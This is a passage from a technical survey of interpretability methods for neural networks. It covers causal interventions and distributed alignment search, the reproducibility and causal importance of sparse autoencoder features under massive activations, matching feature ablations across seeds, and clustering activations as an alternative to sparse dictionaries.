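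That number depends on leaving the remaining part at its shorter length. If we rescale it to length one, as the patching formula requires, the output is the full 5, as it is for the direction that combines the first two numbers. So with either calculation, the check does not favour the genuine direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial here, because rotating the hidden activation makes the two directions swap roles. They argue that GPT-2 is different, because a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. Whether the effect is an illusion therefore depends partly on whether we allow rotations that mix separate parts of the network.

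The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 results. Wu and colleagues consider a patch that changes 4 percent of answers a failure to find anything, and point to an earlier study in which DAS typically reached about 85 percent. They note that halving a tiny preference can count as a 50 percent reduction without changing any answer. Makelov's group had already argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that reliably halves the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Wu's group also criticize a second experiment, on factual recall, because each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts and may simply return the source's answer.

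When Wu and colleagues repeated the search on GPT-2, they got nearly the same results, about 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP. The conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), which Geiger also co-authored, suggests that the effect is strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. There is thus little dispute about where the signal is in GPT-2, and the remaining disagreement is about what an explanation is for. Any direction that works reliably can be used to control the model, but not every such direction shows how the model normally chooses a name.

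### Activations outside the natural range

The copying network never produces the patched activation (3, 2, 1) by itself, because the second number in its natural activations is always zero. Grant and colleagues show that patching commonly produces such unnatural activations. Suppose all natural activations lie in a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If we take the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that swapping single numbers between activations in a region will eventually produce one outside it, unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. They also compared natural and altered activations for DAS, SAE reconstructions, and adding the difference between two groups' averages. In each case, the altered activations differed from the natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other.

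Leaving the natural range is often harmless, for example if later layers ignore the change or respond only to a number's sign. It is a problem when it activates a hidden pathway. In one of Grant's examples, a small network assigns an input to class A if the sum of these three units is positive, and otherwise to class B:

- ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

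The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. Only the first two units are ever active on natural inputs. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) and changes the network's output to A. But the first two units are zero, and the whole effect comes from the third. Adding the same difference to the other B activation also produces A, this time through the first unit, as in natural A inputs. An experimenter who looked only at the outputs would count both interventions as successes.

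Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty when training DAS. For each patched activation, they find natural inputs on which the algorithm's variables have the values that the patched activation should represent. They average the activations on those inputs and penalize the patched activation for its distance from the average. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty moved the patched activations closer to the natural ones without lowering the interchange score. On artificial data, a version that applies the penalty only to the directions under test cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with both scores above 99 percent. The resulting alignments also worked better on classes left out of training.

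The researchers acknowledge that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller. The average can also be a poor target. For example, if the natural activations lie on a circle, their average lies inside it.

Distance is also hard to measure. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that activations in Google's Gemma 3 kept a cosine above 0.99 with the originals after intervention, and treats this as evidence that they stayed within the natural range. The evidence is weak, because 95 percent of natural pairs at the same position had a cosine of at least 0.997. More fundamentally, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason, so there are no correct answers to check a warning signal against.

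Restricting interventions to activations within the natural range sometimes helps choose between equally good sets of features. With the four coloured objects, swapping colours always produces the activation of one of the four, while swapping totals can produce (0, 2), which none of them has. This favours colour and shape over the total, but the result depends on the data as well as the network. If there had been no blue squares, swapping colours could also have produced an activation that never occurs.

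### Aligning any network with any algorithm

DAS looks for variables along straight axes, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if we allow any one-to-one map from activations to variables, practically every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

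- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always give different activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that produces it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can recover the inputs from the activations because the activations keep all the information about them. After a swap, it can compute the algorithm's answer and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer, so in effect the map runs the algorithm and the network only outputs the result.

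The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether one could be learned. On a version of the pair-comparison task, rotations scored well in the early layers of a small network but much worse in the third. Flexible nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly in every layer, and above 80 percent on a network with random weights. The researchers then tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The two smallest models never learned the task, yet nonlinear maps could align them with an algorithm for it. The maps could also align models of every size perfectly when the weights were random.

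All these scores came from swaps held out of training, so testing on new examples is not a sufficient safeguard. For one algorithm, which copies the first item and then computes the answer, flexible maps scored only about 50 percent, probably because the maps were too small. A low score can therefore reflect a limited search instead of a wrong explanation.

To get an informative result, researchers must restrict the map, and each restriction is an assumption about how networks store information. Using the activation's own numbers assumes that variables have their own neurons, while using rotations assumes that variables lie along directions. If a network stored a variable on a curve, a rotation might miss it, and we would wrongly conclude that the network did not use it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model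 that uses a variable stored nonlinearly, although there are cases in small networks trained on artificial tasks. That makes the linear assumption reasonable, but an interchange score cannot confirm it because the score depends on it.

One advantage of rotations is that a high score reflects something the model learned. For the 410-million-parameter model, rotations came close to a perfect score only after full training, while an eight-layer nonlinear map succeeded at every stage, even before training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this kind of comparison with random networks in general, but such comparisons would not catch every mistake. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that linear maps more flexible than rotations can connect causally unrelated features, so that, for example, a subject's gender appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

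Stronger assumptions can make the answer unique. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that a known algorithm can recover a correct high-level description if the causal connections among the low-level variables have a low-rank structure, meaning that a few underlying factors account for them. As with sparsity, the guarantee applies only when the assumption holds, which researchers have to check separately for each network.

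### Association, intervention and counterfactuals

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to explain which claims different kinds of evidence support. Its example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
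| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | We can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer helps to produce refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The change affects refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt where the model complied, which change would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked in this case | Whether it would work on other prompts |

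Even if a direction predicts a property well, changing the activation along it may not affect the model's output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), for example, tests directions that predict a person's birth year from activations in Llama-2-7B. The test swaps the activation's component along such a direction between two prompts and checks whether the model's predicted decade moves towards that of the source prompt, as it should if the model uses the direction.

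Counterfactuals seem easier to test in networks than in people, because we can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. But we still have to specify what stays fixed. If we remove one pathway and another takes over, the answer depends on whether we let the second pathway respond. Joshi and colleagues say we don't yet know when patching gives the correct counterfactual answer in language models.

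A survey of 186 claims in 50 papers suggests that researchers often write as if their evidence were stronger than it is. About half could be read as stronger than the method justified, for example by calling a circuit that passed a patching test "the" circuit for a behaviour. This does not show that half the findings are wrong. The survey's estimates of claim strength were based largely on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers may have used loosely.

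Even the right kind of evidence may leave several explanations that the available experiments cannot distinguish. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. Looking at or weighing them will never reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Likewise, researchers can separate features that always occur together only if they find or create a case in which just one changes.

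### Which explanations remain tied

Causal tests are most decisive against specific proposals. If shape doesn't affect later layers, for example, the test rules out any algorithm in which it does. The same experiment can justify merging groups of activations that have the same effect, as in a causal partition.

When several proposals pass, further experiments can sometimes decide between them. An explanation that depends on a hidden pathway may fail when researchers replace the whole component, move to a different task or keep activations within their natural range. But if the network has redundant mechanisms, both explanations may be true. In a layer that only adds, no swap can show whether the features are colour and shape or their total and difference, because both descriptions give the same output for every possible activation. To choose between them, we have to consider which activations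 occur naturally, what other layers compute, or which description is simpler.

How much this last kind of tie matters depends on the task. Joshi and colleagues suggest that any set of directions that spans the same space is enough to detect a property with a linear classifier. Steering may require only the right group of directions for a concept, while editing a single piece of knowledge requires the individual directions. A dictionary can therefore pass every causal test relevant to classification and still have the wrong entries for editing.

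## Whether reproducible features are also the causally important ones

Researchers may keep different dictionary entries depending on whether they select features that reappear in every training run or features that change the model's output. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tested ten language models and found that the most important entries often did not reappear in other runs. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 entries whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 entries chosen at random. These results run against the expectation that if a network depends heavily on a direction, the data should determine that direction well and every run should find it.

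### The top of the importance ranking

Delisle and Tan trained TopK dictionaries on a middle layer of each model, usually with five seeds. To measure an entry's importance, they ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction, set that entry's coefficient to zero, and recorded how much the prediction loss rose. They matched entries between runs using the usual cosine similarity threshold of 0.7.

In the five most affected models (GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models), an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 entries had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random entries. The two Gemma models showed no such conflict. The table gives the percentage of entries with a match in another run.

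| Entries, ranked by importance | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma 2 2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 10 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| Top 50 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 87.0 |
| Top 150 | 45.8 | 52.8 | 39.0 | 83.3 |
| Top 300 | 60.1 | 69.4 | 62.0 | 81.0 |
| Whole dictionary | 46.6 | 62.9 | 47.8 | 58.1 |

The top 300 entries recur more often than the dictionary as a whole, even in the affected models. Over all entries, the rank correlation between importance and reproducibility was weakly positive, between 0.11 and 0.19. The conflict is therefore limited to the very top of the ranking, but researchers use this part when they pick a few dozen entries by their effects.

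### One direction with most of the variance

The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values that a language model's early layers write into a few of an activation's numbers at a few token positions, often the first. These values make later layers attend to those tokens. Because variance depends on squared distances, a few huge values can dominate it. In the ten models, the direction of greatest variance accounted for between 70 and 99.9 percent of the total variance.

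An SAE must reconstruct this direction accurately to reach a low error. It can do this with a single entry that points along the direction, or equally well with several entries that point only partly along it, as long as their other components cancel. TopK limits how many entries are active but doesn't penalize large coefficients, so it doesn't favor the single entry.

Suppose the main direction is (1, 0) and the activation is (12, 0). One run might learn the entries A = (0.6, 0.8) and B = (0.6, −0.8). With a coefficient of 10 each, they contribute (6, 8) and (6, −8), which add up to (12, 0). The table shows what happens when we remove them.

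| Removed | Reconstruction | Squared error, first number | Squared error, second number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (12, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A | (6, −8) | 36 | 64 |
| A and B | (0, 0) | 144 | 0 |

Removing A leaves B's −8 in the second number with nothing to cancel it. If the second number encodes information about the text, with typical values of 1 or 2, an error of 8 obscures it. The error grows as the entries tilt further from the main direction. If they are (0.1, 0.995) and (0.1, −0.995), each coefficient has to be 60, and removing one entry gives a total squared error of 3,600, compared with 144 for removing both.

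Another run might rebuild the same activation with the single entry (1, 0). Its cosine with both A and B is 0.6, so neither A nor B would count as shared. In three dimensions, the run could also use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), whose cosines with A and B are 0.36. Delisle and Tan prove that an isolated direction has infinitely many exact solutions of this kind, and that in three or more dimensions, the entries of one solution can be as close to perpendicular to those of another as we like.

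Each dictionary had between 38 and 106 of the partly aligned entries, called tiles, which made up about 1 percent of the entries in use. At most 2.6 percent of a model's tiles recurred in another run, but tiles accounted for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of the total damage from ablation. The few entries that pointed almost exactly along the main direction recurred in every run.

To check whether the damage comes from a broken cancellation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top entry perpendicular to the main direction, which left the reconstruction along that direction intact. In GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models, this still caused 88 to 100 percent of the damage from removing the whole entry. A comparison between two layers of Pythia-1.4B also supports this explanation. In a middle layer, where the main direction holds over 90 percent of the variance, 8 percent of the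 top 50 entries recurred, compared with 96 percent in the final layer, where it holds 11 percent.

Removing a tile changes the output, but this does not show that the model uses the tile as a variable. Setting a tile to zero on a token with a massive activation creates a state that the SAE would not normally produce. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each active coefficient with another positive value of the same entry, 83 percent of GPT-2's top 50 entries recurred without any other correction. Only 27.5 percent did in Pythia-1.4B, so a gentler intervention does not always remove the conflict.

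### Taking the main direction out

Delisle and Tan's correction, which they call bypass, keeps the main direction away from the SAE. Let x be the activation after subtracting the average, and v the main direction, with length one. They train the SAE on

x − (v·x)v

and add (v·x)v back to its reconstruction before the language model continues. The SAE no longer has to represent the massive activation, and the model still receives it.

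A simpler correction, without retraining the dictionary, is to remove from the importance ranking every entry whose cosine with the main direction is at least 0.1 in absolute value. This excludes 0.7 to 3.9 percent of the entries in use. The table shows how many of the top 50 entries recur after this correction.

| Model | Original ranking | Filtered ranking | Bypass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
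| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |

After filtering, the new top entries have smaller effects. In GPT-2, removing one raises the loss by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50. The percentage of all dictionary entries shared between seeds hardly changed in most models and stayed between 44 and 68 percent. Massive activations therefore explain why the two criteria conflict among the top entries, but not most of the disagreement between seeds.

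The filtered ranking also led to more useful entries in three of the four models. Delisle and Tan chose five entries from each top 50 and copied their coefficients from a sentence with a singular subject into one with a plural subject, or the reverse. An edit succeeded if the model switched between "is" and "are", and if copying from a sentence in which only another noun had changed made no difference. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, the success rate rose from zero with the original ranking to 9, 32 and 4 percent with the filtered one. In Gemma 2 2B it was about 65 percent with either ranking. Edits that worked in one run also worked in the others; replacing the chosen entries with their matches from another run changed the success rates by less than about half a percentage point.

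A penalty on the size of coefficients has a similar effect on the ranking. In the example, A and B need coefficients that add up to 20, while the single entry (1, 0) needs only 12, so an L1 penalty favours the single entry. Adding such a penalty to TopK on GPT-2 raised the share of top entries that recur from 6 to 95 percent, with almost the same sparsity and reconstruction. This may be partly why L1 dictionaries agreed more between seeds in earlier experiments. But the number of partly aligned entries rose from 65 to about 1,307 per run, although the example suggests they should disappear, and 72 percent of them now recurred. The penalty apparently makes different runs produce similar partly aligned entries, which the example does not explain.

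The main direction also inflates reconstruction scores. If it holds a share w of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is the reported unexplained share divided by 1 − w. The Qwen dictionaries explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Bypass reduced this to 22 percent.

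### Why stable features can still carry most of the signal

Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable entries matter more to GPT-2's predictions than unstable ones, but they removed random groups of entries, so their result describes typical entries. Ablating entries one at a time and ranking them by effect instead picks out the entries with the largest effects. If one unstable entry in twenty has a very large effect and the others have almost none, unstable entries can have a small average effect and still fill the top 50.

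Removing entries in groups also hides cancellations, since removing both A and B leaves no error in the second number. In GPT-2, the separate effects of the top 50 entries on the loss add up to 4.8. When Delisle and Tan simultaneously removed 455 entries that were more aligned with the main direction than usual, the loss rose by only 2.4.

The two experiments may also have used rather different activations. Gerasimov's dictionary explained 89 percent of the variance, which is much closer to the 86 percent that Delisle and Tan's explained outside the main direction than to the 99.6 percent it explained in total. This suggests that the main direction was less dominant in Gerasimov's data, perhaps because of how the group sampled or scaled the activations. The choice of tokens can matter a great deal. When Delisle and Tan left the first token position out of the importance ranking, the share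 of GPT-2's top 50 entries that recur rose from 5.5 to 70 percent without retraining. Leaving out that position would probably help less with Qwen, where the main direction holds 99.7 percent of the variance even without it.

### Ablating a feature and its match

All these comparisons treat two entries as the same feature if their directions are similar. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests whether such entries also have the same effect, using two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The experiment pairs the entries of two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, ablates an entry, separately ablates its match, and compares the resulting changes in the model's output. If these changes are δ and δ′, the output error is

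ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. For example, if ablating the first entry changes the output by (2, 0) and ablating its match changes it by (1, 0), the error is 1/4 and the pair just passes. A match that changes the output by (2, 1) has the same error, because an extra side effect counts as much as a missing part of the original effect.

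The table shows results for five SAEs in each setting. A strong match requires a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the decoder directions and the encoder rows.

| Setting | Pairs that pass | Strong matches that pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 304 of 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 |

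No pair passed when the second SAE kept its random initial directions, or when the matches were shuffled among trained entries. One pair passed in a third control, which used SAEs trained on random vectors with the same covariances as the real activations. The passes are therefore very unlikely to be accidental. However, even among strongly matched pairs at DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of 512 failed.

Similar directions are not enough because an entry's contribution to an activation also depends on its coefficient. We can apply the same error formula to the contributions themselves, before any later layer processes them. For directions of length one, it becomes

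1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ is the cosine between the two entries' coefficients over all tokens, and r is the ratio of the coefficients' overall sizes. ρ is near 1 if the entries are active on the same tokens in the same proportions. Two entries with identical directions (c = 1) and equally large coefficients (r = 1) still have an error of 1 if ρ is 0.5.

The formula also shows that the usual threshold is lenient. Suppose two entries are active on exactly the same tokens and equally strongly, but their directions have a cosine of 0.7. The error is 1 + 1 − 1.4 = 0.6, more than twice the limit of 0.25. Even with the most favourable r, the error is 1 − (cρ)², or 0.51 in this case. Meeting the limit requires cρ to be at least 0.87, so many pairs that earlier studies count as shared would fail this test at the layer where the SAE was trained.

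A rule based on this layer error wrongly predicted the result of the output test for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the cosines of decoder directions and encoder rows. The layer error also takes much less computation than the output test because it does not require running the later layers for every ablation. But it can miss differences that later layers amplify. One pair had a layer error of 0.18 but an output error of 0.45, and it still failed the output test on new images.

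The second SAE may split a feature across several entries, so that no single match could reproduce its effect. The experiment therefore also approximated the first entry's contribution with a fitted weighted sum of the contributions of all the second SAE's entries. In the half-size setting, this raised the number of passes only from 1,790 to 1,852, so splitting explains few of the failures.

The test divides by the size of the first effect, so a pair can pass even if both effects are small. It shows whether two entries have similar effects, but not whether the model depends on them. The SAEs in this experiment were trained with an L1 penalty on activations from image models, so the pass rates may differ for TopK dictionaries trained on language models.

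### Selectivity and causal force

Researchers often choose an entry because it responds to one thing and hardly anything else. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested whether the most selective entries are also the most causally important. His study has five stages: stating hypotheses, extracting features, testing them by intervention, retesting them on altered prompts, and using them as monitors. He used the task in which GPT-2 reads about two people, such as Mary and John, and has to name the one who receives something. He trained a small SAE of 1,024 entries on 2,000 of these prompts. For each of 16 names, he found at least one entry that was much more active when that name was the right answer.

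He measured an entry's selectivity by dividing its average activity when its name was the right answer by its average activity when that name was the wrong one. He then ablated ten of these entries and measured how much this lowered GPT-2's log odds of the right name over the wrong one.

| Entry for | Selectivity ratio | Fall in log odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
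| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

The correlation over all ten entries was −0.56, but ten pairs of unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 9 percent of the time. Munigety writes that the three most selective entries had the three smallest effects, but Dan, the least selective, had a smaller effect than Adam. The results are good evidence that high selectivity does not guarantee a large effect, but weak evidence that the most selective entries generally have the smallest effects.

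Two further results make single ablations harder to interpret. Removing 15 of the entries together still left GPT-2 correct on 98 percent of the prompts, so a small effect may mean other parts of the model can perform the same function. And when Munigety reworded the prompts, the entries stayed nearly as active, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42. An entry can therefore keep detecting the same thing while its influence on the output changes. The study used a single SAE, so we do not know whether other runs would find the same entries.

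### Stable effects with unstable entries

Entries could also be causally important without being reproducible if each run found different entries that had much the same effect. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, report something like this for networks trained to solve equations from physics, such as the heat equation. Each network takes a place and a time as input and returns the value of the solution there. The researchers trained three networks for each of six equations, and three SAEs on the last hidden layer of each network. Matched entries from different SAE seeds had an average cosine similarity of only 0.35, and 1 to 2 percent reached 0.7.

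For each physical quantity, such as the steepness of the solution, Patil and colleagues ablated the dictionary entry that tracked it best and measured how much of the space-time grid contained 80 percent of the resulting change. For the heat equation, this was 17 percent of the grid, compared with 70 percent for principal components. They report that this localization is stable across seeds and conclude that it is a property of the network rather than of any particular dictionary.

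The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The stability claim is based on varying the networks' seeds, so it doesn't compare different SAEs trained on the same network. The researchers report a variation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but their main table gives spreads of 0.11 to 0.33. The causal test also adds little evidence. The output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so ablating an entry changes the output at each point by the entry's coefficient there times a constant. The map of the effect therefore has the same shape as the map of the entry's activity, and a localized effect only means that the entry is active in a small region.

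The disagreement between their dictionaries is also unsurprising. On average, between 77 and 141 entries were active at a time, while each activation had only 128 dimensions. Any 129 vectors in a 128-dimensional space are linearly dependent, so the classical condition for a unique sparse code cannot hold when more than 64 entries are active.

Ghosh and colleagues provide better evidence that dictionaries can be about equally useful for interventions even when their entries differ. They also scored their SAEs on several SAEBench tests that ablate or alter selected entries. One test checks whether ablating the entries for one class of text leaves the other classes unaffected. On this test, SAEs trained on 5 million activations scored close to those trained on 500 million, even where hardly any of their entries matched. Other intervention scores varied without a clear trend as the amount of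 data grew. These tests select whichever entries work best in each dictionary, so they can give similar scores even if the selected entries differ.

### What a combined criterion would have to require

A criterion that combines reproducibility with causal effect has to do more than keep the entries that score high on both usual measures. In the affected models, researchers would first have to exclude the dominant direction from the importance ranking, or most of the top entries would be tiles. They would also have to ablate some entries in groups, because ablating one entry alone can exaggerate its importance by breaking a cancellation, or understate it if another part of the model compensates.

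To match two entries, researchers would have to compare what they contribute, including when and how strongly they are active, as well as their directions. They could use the layer error to reject most false matches with little computation, and reserve the output test for the entries they want to rely on. They would still need to set a separate minimum effect size, because pairs with small effects can pass the output test. They would also have to measure the effects on more than one kind of text, since rewording the prompts halved them in Munigety's experiment.

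Even these requirements would not remove errors that all runs share, such as absorption, because the faulty entries could have the same large effect in every run. A strict criterion would also reject many entries. At layer 6 of DINOv2, only 50 of 640 sampled entries passed the output test with their matches in all four other runs. Some of the rejected entries may represent real features that the other runs missed.

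## Whether plain clustering works as well as sparse dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume that each activation is a sum of a few features. Clustering assumes only that activations with something important in common lie close together, and it takes far less computation. If clusters worked as well for the same tasks, researchers would have little reason to accept the stronger assumption and the extra computation.

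Researchers have clustered neural network activations since at least 1990, when Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in sentences of two or three words, then ran a hierarchical cluster analysis on its activations. Nouns and verbs formed separate clusters. The nouns split into animate and inanimate, and the verbs split by whether they require an object, allow one or never take one. Elman had not given the network these categories. They emerged because words that tend to precede the same words ended up with similar activations.

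### Building a partition in one pass

K-means needs the number of clusters in advance and goes through the data many times. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoids both with a method called leader clustering. It has four steps:

1. Centring. Subtract a fixed centre μ from each activation a, and scale the result to length one: φ(a) = (a − μ)/‖a − μ‖. This removes the large offset that activations share, which inflates their cosines.
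2. Threshold. Measure the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between pairs of activations in a sample, and take the p-th percentile as the threshold. With p = 1, two activations count as close if they are nearer to each other than about 99 percent of the pairs.
3. Exemplars. Go through the activations one at a time. If the nearest existing exemplar is within the threshold, the activation joins its region. If not, the activation becomes the exemplar of a new region.
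4. Stopping. Stop when a whole batch of 16,384 activations has produced no new region. Later text could still produce one.

The method represents each region by a fixed exemplar. When Rumbelow used a running average instead, the averages drifted as activations were added, and a few huge regions often ended up with most of the data. An average may also be a vector that the network never produces. The method records each region's mean but doesn't use it to decide which activations belong there.

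The researcher chooses p instead of the number of regions. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, p = 10 gave 203 regions and p = 1 gave 20,295.

The result also depends on the order of the data. Suppose three activations point at 0, 30 and 70 degrees, and the threshold corresponds to 50 degrees. If the 30-degree activation comes first, the other two are close enough to join it, and there is one region. If either of the others comes first, there are two regions, because 0 and 70 degrees are too far apart.

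To see how much this matters, Rumbelow built five partitions from the same text in different orders, at each of three values of p. She paired their regions with the Hungarian algorithm and called a region stable if its mean had a high average cosine with its partners. A statistic from a single partition predicts this fairly well:

D = log₁₀(nc²)

Here n is the number of members in a region and c is their coherence, the length of the average of their unit vectors. Coherence is 1 if the vectors all point the same way. A region with 1,000 members and a coherence of 0.5 has a D of 2.4, and one with 5 members and a coherence of 0.95 has a D of 0.65. The rank correlation between D and stability was about 0.68. The average cosine was between 0.80 and 0.83 in the fifth of regions with the highest D, and between 0.59 and 0.62 in the fifth with the lowest.

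Most of this comes from size, since the logarithm of n alone gave correlations of 0.62 to 0.65. Rumbelow presents being able to flag unstable regions from one build as an advantage over SAEs, but Lim and colleagues can do much the same for TopK dictionaries by measuring crowding. So partitions have unstable features too, and the experiment doesn't show that they are more stable than SAEs, because it didn't run the same test on SAEs.

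### Detecting concepts on AxBench

The strongest result for clustering comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark on which Arad and colleagues tested steering. *AxBench* also tests detection, meaning how well a method can tell texts that contain a concept from texts that do not. Its 500 concepts come from the automatic descriptions of SAE entries, and a language model wrote texts containing each concept. Some of the texts without the concept are deliberately hard cases that use a related word in a different sense. For a concept about river banks, such a text might mention a bank that lends money.

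A detector gives every text a number, and its AUROC is the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher number than a random text without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Rumbelow followed the procedure of SAE-A, the benchmark's best SAE method. She scored each text by the highest cosine between any of its tokens and a region's mean. For each concept, she picked the region that best separated 144 labelled texts, then tested that region alone on 72 new texts. SAE-A picks one of 16,384 dictionary entries in the same way. The table shows results for layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

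| Detector | What the labels are for | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, or difference between averages | Fitting a direction | 0.946 |
| Partition with 5,796 regions, region means | Choosing a region | 0.937 |
| Word counts | Fitting a classifier | 0.931 |
| SAE-A | Choosing an entry | 0.911 |
| Same partition, exemplars instead of means | Choosing a region | 0.832 |
| SAE entry that the concept came from | Nothing | 0.755 |

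Building the partition took 3.6 million activations, while training the SAE took about 4 billion. The score of 0.937 was the best of ten configurations, but it was not a fluke, because four of the five partitions, including one with only 686 regions, beat SAE-A when Rumbelow used region means.

The lead over SAE-A is weak evidence against sparse dictionaries. A classifier that only counts words also beat SAE-A at this layer, so the test there seems to reward sensitivity to vocabulary. Wu and colleagues tested four layers across two models, and on average word counts and SAE-A were almost level, at 0.914 and 0.917. Rumbelow tested only the layer where word counts had their largest lead. The SAE was also at a disadvantage because its training data came from the base version of Gemma, whereas Rumbelow built her partition from the chat version's activations. However, the concepts came from descriptions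 of SAE entries, which should favour the SAE.

The test also doesn't use the partition's boundaries. The detector measures how closely a token's activation aligns with a region's mean, whether or not the token belongs to that region, so it treats the means as dictionary directions. The result shows that clustering can find useful directions with very little compute, but it doesn't show whether one label per activation is enough.

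The directions that clustering finds mostly differ from the SAE's. On another layer of Gemma, Rumbelow compared the 100 highest-scoring tokens for each region with the 100 highest-scoring tokens for each SAE entry. With 203 regions, about one in five of them had a close counterpart in the SAE. With 20,295 regions, only 6.7 percent of the SAE's entries had a close counterpart among the region means. Either method could still represent the other's concepts in a different form.

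### Clusters that a judge can recognize

Ordinary k-means also gives readable groups on a larger model. A 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used k-means to divide a million activations from layer 20 into 64 clusters, then repeatedly split every cluster in two until there were 2,048. Some of the 64 clusters were mostly verbs, others mostly adjectives, place names or biomedical terms. A cluster of nouns split into physical things and abstract or social ones, much as Elman's nouns had split by animacy. But not every split was meaningful. When the verb cluster split, "is", "was" and "are" appeared in both halves.

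To measure readability, the experimenter gave a language model two sets of 20 text snippets, one from a single cluster and one from 20 different clusters, and asked it which was which. The model was right about 97 percent of the time for clusters and 79 percent for SAE entries.

The experimenter attributes this gap to the snippets not being comparable. Each set contained the 20 best examples of its cluster or SAE entry. Each of the 64 clusters had about 161,000 candidates, so its 20 examples were the top 0.01 percent. Each of the SAE's 65,536 entries had only about 39 candidates, so its 20 examples were roughly the top half, and weak activations of an SAE entry are often hard to interpret. A fair comparison would take the same fraction from both, and might well remove the difference.

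The experimenter also tested whether clusters affect the output, by replacing the activation at the last token of a prompt with one pointing towards a cluster's centre. After "import java", a centre for the "org" in Java package names made the model continue with an "org" package. In the middle of a sentence, a centre for full stops made it start a new sentence. These are the only two examples, and there is no success rate or comparison with other directions. The replacement changes the token's whole direction, so an activation copied from any real full stop would probably have the same effect. The examples show that a cluster's centre can substitute for its members, but not that the network uses the cluster as a unit.

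### How much variance clusters explain

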